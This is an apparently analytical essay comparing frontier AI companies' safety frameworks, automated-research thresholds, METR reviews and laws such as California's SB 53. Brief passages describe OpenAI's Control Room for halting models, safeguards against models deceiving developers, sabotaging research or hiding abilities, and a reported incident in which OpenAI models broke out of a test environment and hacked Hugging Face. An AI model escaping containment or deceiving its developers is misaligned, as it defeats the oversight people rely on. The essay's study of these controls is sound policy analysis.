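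On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from research through internal use to public release. The document appears to supplement version 2 of the Preparedness Framework rather than replace it, since it is organized by these stages and not by dangerous abilities. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI keeps frontier training environments off the open internet and has other models try to break out of them. A system called Control Room tracks research jobs. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a manager deciding to stop a job, and the jobs also stop if Control Room fails. OpenAI also says it will pause internal training or postpone a release if a model can't meet its safety standards, as it did when GPT-6.1 Astra needed more time.

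The 35-second figure is as exact as anything in the three companies' documents, and engineers can test it. It measures how quickly OpenAI can stop a model after someone decides to, but it doesn't establish when they should make that decision, which is what a capability threshold is supposed to do.

Google DeepMind has changed its framework the least. Under the Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1, a model can receive formal attention earlier, and the company now recommends stronger security at the biological weapons threshold. It still does not say who approves a safety case.

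### The biological weapons case under the current texts

The hypothetical company from the 2025 comparison has a finished model that helps novices make biological weapons. Its filters and security each need four more months of work. A rival will launch in two weeks, and the company is training a larger successor.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic would readily recognize the model as dangerous, because its threshold still describes people with an undergraduate science degree or similar training. It could not release the model to the public without filters at least as robust as its original ones. A crude filter that refused every question about viruses might qualify, as it might have in 2025. The filter requirement would still apply after the rival's launch, because Anthropic says it will keep this promise regardless of what other companies do.

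Anthropic would now face far fewer consequences if its security measures were late. It has promised to maintain ASL-3 security, so running the model on poorly protected servers would break the policy. But Anthropic no longer commits to isolating the weights, deleting them or withdrawing the model. It also doesn't have to stop training a successor that matches the current model's capabilities. The appendix on competitors would not impose these requirements either, because neither model has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic would only have to "strongly consider" a pause.

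Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, so the public would learn something at launch. If Anthropic used the model only internally, it would not have to publish within 30 days, because that requirement covers misalignment and automated research but not biological weapons.

OpenAI would still classify the model as High and hold back the release until its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, unless the chief executive accepted the remaining risk. In 2025, nothing in OpenAI's framework provided for stopping the successor's training at this level. OpenAI now says it will pause internal training when a model falls short of the company's safety standards. OpenAI sets those standards and decides whether a model meets them, so it keeps plenty of discretion. But this is a more direct promise to stop training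 than any in version 3.4 that would apply here.

Google DeepMind would need an approved safety case before an external release. It would aim for better security than in 2025 but could still judge a lower level adequate. It could also continue training the successor.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2 and the November document) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters are late | No release without filters as robust as the first ASL-3 set | No release until the risk is low enough, but the chief executive may accept what remains | No release without an approved safety case |
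| Security is late | Breaks a promise, with no set consequence | Breaks a requirement; OpenAI may pause training or postpone release | Company may judge a lower level adequate |
| Successor in training | Continues; Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | Pauses if OpenAI finds that it falls short of safety standards | Continues |
| Role of rivals | None for the filters; the board and Trust must approve a case that relies largely on rivals' risks | May adjust safeguards under stated conditions | May count in a safety case or a security decision |

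Anthropic's policy is still the most specific of the three in several places. It describes the attackers in more detail, specifies what a Risk Report must contain and when it is due, and sets a measurable minimum standard for filters. Its filter requirement is also slightly more demanding than OpenAI's, because the policy does not expressly allow anyone to release a model with weaker filters. But it no longer contains the provisions on stolen weights and on training that made it clearly the strictest in 2025.

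The gap is wider for a model that could help experts create a new pandemic pathogen. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends, but does not promise, security that would stop a well-funded attacker from stealing the weights. OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It might apply that rule to only part of its work and for only a few weeks, as the Astra episode showed, but Anthropic has no equivalent rule.

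## Anthropic meets its automated research threshold in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. It is the most consequential threshold in version 3.4 of the policy, because a model has to pass it before the policy can require Anthropic to delay on account of its competitors. Anthropic worries that faster AI research could make all the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

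### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five of what those employees cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would qualify.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

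Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years at that rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company would need an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one, to double its pace.

Anthropic warns that doubling the overall pace of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. If AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year. With computing power still growing threefold, effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half years' progress at the old rate. Two years' progress would be 81-fold growth. To reach that without computing power growing any faster, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times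 the normal pace.

The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Suppose a company sped up by half for other reasons, such as buying more chips, and kept that up for three generations. The faster pace would become part of its baseline, and the company would have to reach three times its original pace to cross the threshold. Version 2.2 estimated the baseline at about 35-fold growth a year, while the ninefold figure in version 3.4 is only an illustration.

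### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's evidence on automated research had already drawn criticism in the spring. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant part of the company's February Risk Report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence was too weak to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its tests of the model.

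*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, reported that Anthropic's models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests by August. The tests could no longer measure how far the models were from the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low.

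The public version of the report, published on 14 August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

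METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work would produce 11 days less than two years of progress at the earlier pace. In the policy's example, effective compute would grow about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it was right. The public wording was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, but it didn't show how close that estimate was to two.

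On 8 July, a week before the report's cutoff date for covering its models, Anthropic had narrowed the threshold so that a steady overall pace no longer met it. The change probably did not decide the August result, even though its timing looks convenient, because Anthropic's own indicators showed the overall pace increasing.

In the same report, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and it raised its assessment of that risk. The firmest promise in version 3.4 covers these classifiers. Publishing a Risk Report exposed the gap, but only after most of a year.

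### METR's estimate of the pace

METR published its review of the August section on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic released the report. METR thought Anthropic's models could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

On the same day, METR released a broader study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Its main findings, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

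ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the result as development twice as fast as last year, but METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. In the policy's example, the low end would mean about 17-fold growth a year and the high end 729-fold. The threshold of 81-fold growth is well inside that range.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz noted that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who could test only released models would have seen a slower trend than Anthropic's staff did.

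Ajeya Cotra of METR read the new study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This does not strictly contradict METR's review, which concerned the situation in July. Anthropic's definitions made the disagreement easier to describe, since everyone knew they were arguing about whether a ratio exceeded two, but did not make it easy to settle.

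The public has much less evidence to judge by, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is reasonable, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a rival do the same. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

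### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its prospectus described the risk of accelerating research. It filed *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the three versions.

In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it distinguished from what it had observed in current models. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

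A day before the last amendment, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

The two documents are compatible because the second route depends on the pace of progress across models, including progress that Anthropic expects, and doesn't require any single model to produce a doubling. Mythos 5.2 could fall short while Anthropic forecast that its successors would bring the overall pace above the threshold.

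It is reasonable to treat forecasts as evidence, because benchmark results come in after the research that produced a model has finished, and a company that waited for them might learn of an acceleration months late. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Anthropic's decision to act on forecasts was more cautious than waiting for benchmarks, and it counts against the suspicion that a company will always interpret a threshold in its own favor.

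A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Anthropic's incentives were also unusual, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors and crossing the threshold no longer burdened Anthropic much.

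Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and version 3.4 did not clearly require one. The next Risk Report was not due until February 2027, and the 30-day deadline for analyzing riskier internal models applies only to models that already exist.

### What the finding required

Anthropic took on few new duties when it met the threshold. Some of the relevant provisions apply whether or not the company has met it, others apply only to a particular model, and the most demanding are recommendations.

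| Step | Its status under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Discuss the threshold in the next Risk Report | Required, by mid-February 2027 |
| Security research, activity logs, alignment tests and red-teaming | Company plans, which Anthropic says it will carry out |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Required if the report covers a model that has crossed and its redactions hide important information |
| Security near RAND's level 4 and controls on malicious insiders | Recommended to the whole industry |
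| Delay training or release | Required only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk |

The provisions on outside review and delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold. That definition works well for the first route to the threshold, where a particular model can replace the staff, but badly for the second, where a company can meet the threshold without any one model having crossed it. After 10 November, Anthropic had met its threshold but had not publicly called any of its models highly capable.

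The wording on delay comes closer to covering this situation because it includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the models behind its forecast were only weeks away, the first condition for a delay might already apply, but outsiders cannot tell because the prospectus gave no dates.

Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. That is hard to argue after its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in his essay of 30 November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has not announced that either case for a mandatory delay applies.

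Compulsory outside review would improve on Anthropic's voluntary reviews because reviewers may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic had more control over the voluntary reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could veto the review's publication, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

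METR (2026) had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, partly to learn whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The tests may have been useful evidence, but METR said the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in the company's policies. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Whether the policy caused the training delay

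Twenty days after the announcement to investors, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time." It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, the process of making AI systems act in line with human intentions.

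The delay and the 14-day waiting period were separate choices, and the policy required neither. Neither length of time appears in version 3.4. Amodei described the steps as voluntary, and the passage on the delay does not mention the threshold. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic was not reacting to a security incident. Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" pausing did not oblige it to pause, since it could consider a pause and decide against it.

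The policy may have had some indirect influence. Anthropic used the time to work on security for its weights, which is also one of the main subjects of its recommendations at the research threshold. The forecasts that led it to declare the threshold met may also have persuaded its leaders to slow down. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had written in its October Roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models might also need measures on the pace of development, which suggests the company already saw a gap in its rules.

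On the same evidence, version 2.2 might have required Anthropic to stop training months earlier. Under its closest equivalent threshold, AI R&D-5, Anthropic had to restrict further training if it lacked ASL-4 security, and it bore the burden of showing that a model was well short of the threshold. The two versions measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic could hardly have claimed to be well short of two when its central estimate was just below two. The argument over 1.97 would have mattered much less, and any pause would have lasted until the required security was ready.

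Under the new arrangement, Anthropic decides when the delay ends, and will extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a comparison of press coverage. This condition is sensible if Anthropic is sincere, but the company has not published a standard that others could use to judge its progress.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause announced so publicly. Both points are reasonable, but an outsider would need Anthropic's original training schedule to work out how much time it had given up.

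Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. The delay may still hurt the company if a rival overtakes it.

The 14-day waiting period is easier to verify. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter on the essay, safety and security teams can use a new model during that time, and Amodei called such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Employees might disagree about whether a new model "advances the frontier", which starts the wait, or whether a project that improves both safety and performance is allowed.

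The wait also slows research less than its length suggests, because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model would have made their work 10% faster, they lose a little over one day's progress in a two-week wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", in a comment that Semblen's summary attributes to Common Dreams. The same researchers would lose only six to nine days of progress in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. A longer wait would also give testers more time to find problems before the model started helping to build its successor.

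Amodei hopes to formalize the steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end the waiting period without even the board vote it needs to amend the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two thresholds in this area. The table lists those in version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| Threshold | What it takes to reach it |
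|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all of its research staff at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, second route | AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generational improvement takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
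| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could replace any team working on AI capabilities, at a similar cost |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

Anthropic would meet its threshold by the second route long before a company working at the same speed reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's threshold requires cutting the time for a "generational" improvement to one-fifth, which means working five times as fast. In Anthropic's example, a year at five times the usual pace would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000, compared with 81 at twice the pace. On METR's central estimate of a doubling, Anthropic would have met its own threshold but remained far from OpenAI's, though the exact distance is uncertain because "generational" is undefined.

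Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach, but OpenAI has promised to do more once its own is reached. OpenAI must halt further development at Critical, whereas Anthropic mostly has to report and can carry on with its plans. If research sped up to three times its old pace and stayed there, neither company's policy would necessarily stop it, because Anthropic would be past its threshold with no clear duty to delay and OpenAI would still be short of Critical.

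OpenAI's High threshold, which does not require a halt, probably comes earlier than either. A company whose models write most of its code would struggle to argue that those models help its researchers less than a capable assistant would.

Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold could be stricter or looser than Anthropic's, depending on how Google DeepMind interprets "substantially". It might count a 50% increase in pace, or decide that even a doubling is too small. Its criterion of replacing any capabilities team is closer to Anthropic's first route, although Anthropic allows a much higher cost and requires models to replace the entire research staff.

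OpenAI had not declared a model Critical for self-improvement by 1 September 2026, when Astra became its first Critical model in any area. Since then, its leaders have proposed limits that would apply across companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours of its publication in September, according to Parekh. His support does not show how close Google DeepMind thinks it is to its own thresholds.

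Better shared measurements might make such positions easier to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI is related to the threshold but cannot replace it. AI could do nine-tenths of the work without doubling the pace of progress if researchers still had to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments.

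Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a more exact measure based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to pass a given limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) discussed the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in response, and offered to work on shared measures.

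Loss can be measured more consistently than a "dramatic acceleration", because two engineers who test the same model on the same text should get the same result. But Kaplan pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under a limit on loss alone while making its models much better at research.

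## Laws and outside assessors that can hold a company to its policy

Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July without needing outside permission, and only it can decide when its training delay ends. For most of these policies' history, no law required developers to follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) created that duty when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union has related rules, and New York's begin in 2027. Since October, outside assessors have also begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

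### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply matters most here because it lets the state enforce promises the company chose to make.

The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act starts at 10²⁵. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models.

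A company has to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own protocols. The final act contains neither requirement. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

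A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so a safeguard that was missing for 90 days might count once or many times. Every covered company has annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. The act also gives the state no power to stop a launch.

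The act lets companies weaken their frameworks without the state's approval. A company that makes a "material modification", which the act does not define, must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a safeguard and release a model weeks before explaining the change. Anthropic's own rule for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is stricter on timing because it requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

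SB 53 could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, even if the RSP had been the company's legal framework in February 2026. The act would have required only that Anthropic publish the new policy and its reasons for the change, which it did.

The act closes some gaps that the policies left open. A large developer must now publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, which would now be unlawful if the model were large enough to be covered. Companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who manage these risks, and may not retaliate against them for reporting violations to the Attorney General. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no such channel.

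Officials also receive information that the public does not. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries partly replace Anthropic's abandoned promise to notify the US government about more dangerous models, but they go to a state agency and cover only internal use.

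### The European Code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about what a framework must contain. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each severe risk they identify. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. This last requirement prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models become more dangerous.

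Signatories also agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin. This is closer to Anthropic's old pause commitment than anything in SB 53 is. The company still chooses the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, but it must give the European Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model.

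The Commission has much stronger powers than California's Attorney General. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. But the fines are for breaching the Act, and breaking a promise in the Code is not automatically a breach, because a company can try to show that it complied some other way.

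New York's legislature initially went further than California's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53.

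New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

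### Which document binds each company

Anthropic's legal framework in California is its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP. Anthropic published that framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to meet the act and other regulations, and announced that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements", but the company handles duties that go beyond the RSP in other documents.

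Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The framework sorts models into tiers for these risks and explains what safeguards the company uses, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. It is therefore broader than the current RSP, which GovAI noted no longer covers nuclear, radiological or cyber risks.

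Anthropic's description does not mention most of the RSP's more distinctive promises:

- the pause commitment, which was still in the RSP when Anthropic published the compliance framework
- approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision relies largely on rivals' risks
- delays that depend on what competitors do
- the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the regular public Risk Reports, both of which Anthropic introduced later
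- the threshold for automated research

The RSP and the compliance framework both cover chemical and biological weapons and security. Even on these subjects, a prosecutor would need to find a matching promise in the compliance framework before treating a breach of the RSP as a breach of SB 53. For example, the RSP's requirement that new filters be at least as robust as the first ones does not automatically have legal force.

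SB 53 does not cover the research threshold, which is a large omission. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control, and does not treat faster AI research as a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, but this created no obvious new duty under the act. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), listed fully automated AI research among the problems that California still has to address.

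SB 53 can still apply indirectly to the RSP. It bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, wherever it makes them, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report that it monitored all internal use of a model when it knew it monitored only half, the Attorney General could sue over the false statement, even though the promise to publish Risk Reports is voluntary.

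OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its legal framework under SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two frameworks have fairly similar thresholds but differ on what happens once a threshold is reached.

| Preparedness Framework (version 2) | Frontier Governance Framework |
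|---|---|
| High for biology: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tier 2, in almost the same words |
| High for cyberattacks: automates whole operations or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities | Tier 2, in almost the same words |
| Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | No specific halt at tier 3 |
| Chief executive may accept remaining risk | No officer named; points to the Preparedness Framework for details of governance |
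| Conditions for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release | None |
| Loss of control is a research subject | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

The missing halt requirement could matter in practice. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Fortune (2026) quoted two critics who thought the models appeared to have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. If they were right, that framework required OpenAI to halt development. Under the legal framework, the critics would have had to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable, which is harder to prove than that OpenAI failed to make a required halt.

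For the EU, OpenAI describes the same document as only a public summary of its full Safety and Security Framework, so outsiders can't tell how exact the full version is.

Google has the same duty to publish and follow a framework, but it is less clear which document a court would hold it to. If Google relied on the Frontier Safety Framework, its firmest enforceable promise would be to get a safety case approved before externally releasing a model at a critical level. The Attorney General could check whether the "appropriate governance function" had approved the safety case. A breach of Google's looser promise on security would be much harder to prove.

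### Whether liability rewards vague wording

A company may have a reason to write less in its policy if the policy is enforceable. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, told Forlini that under SB 53 companies choose the rules and then "have to follow through" (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

Suppose one company promises to fix every serious jailbreak within seven days. It deals with 40 a year and misses the deadline for two, so it breaks its framework twice and risks $2 million in penalties. A competitor promises only to fix them "promptly" and takes ten days each time. The competitor is slower but might never face a penalty, because ten days could count as prompt. A lawyer for the first company would probably advise it to remove the seven-day deadline from its framework.

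The separate legal documents are some evidence of this pressure. Anthropic kept its most distinctive promises in a policy it calls voluntary. OpenAI uses its tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and it relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the companies also had ordinary reasons to write separate documents. SB 53's definition of catastrophe differs from theirs, and European law requires them to cover risks such as manipulation.

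Vague wording is also riskier for a company when outsiders can interpret it. Before 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI could decide for itself what "promptly" meant. Now a judge might decide that ten days was too slow. Companies can limit this risk by promising to use their own judgment instead of promising a result. If OpenAI promises a holistic judgment, a court can check whether it made one more easily than whether the judgment was right.

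Legislators could set minimum content for every framework, such as a deadline for fixing jailbreaks. A company with a seven-day deadline would then gain nothing by deleting the number. It might change the deadline to 60 days, but readers could see the change and compare it with other companies' deadlines. To prevent very weak deadlines, legislators would have to set a maximum, and the state would then be writing part of the policy.

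SB 53's ten topics are a weak version of this solution, because a company can address all of them in general terms. The European requirement for measurable tiers is stronger. OpenAI wrote its legal framework to satisfy both sets of rules, and the framework suggests that minimum content rules improve coverage more than precision. It contains tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. But OpenAI has not written any tiers for manipulation, and its loss-of-control tiers depend on terms such as "nuanced situational awareness" that two experts could easily read differently.

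California could still require more detail. Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail to require among the choices the state must make as it implements the act.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 less than six weeks after the act took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was its first launch treated as High for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

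The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered another requirement in the Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Models with High cyber abilities needed safeguards against misalignment, in case they deceived their developers, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added these safeguards before the launch.

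OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. There it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

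Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the original wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one.

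OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not confirm that the model had High cyber abilities, but assumed as a precaution that it did. It also had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy, yet concluded that the model fell short. The substitute tests may have justified that conclusion, but it would have been harder to defend under the burden of proof in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

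The timing of OpenAI's explanation is another weakness. If the statement in the safety report materially changed the rule, rather than explaining what the framework had always meant, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act's good-faith exemption would not settle the matter, because it covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the original sentence required.

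No court has ruled on the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it remains unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, no penalty, settlement or public finding had emerged.

The dispute supports both parts of the argument about vagueness. OpenAI's requirement was fairly specific, so outsiders could compare it with the company's conduct, but it was not specific enough to rule out a defense. The legal framework OpenAI published in May promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and does not repeat the disputed rule. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change, since it was also preparing for European enforcement. Still, the new wording would make the same complaint much harder to bring.

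In September, Forlini reported, the Midas Project made a different complaint, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had assigned none of its new risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

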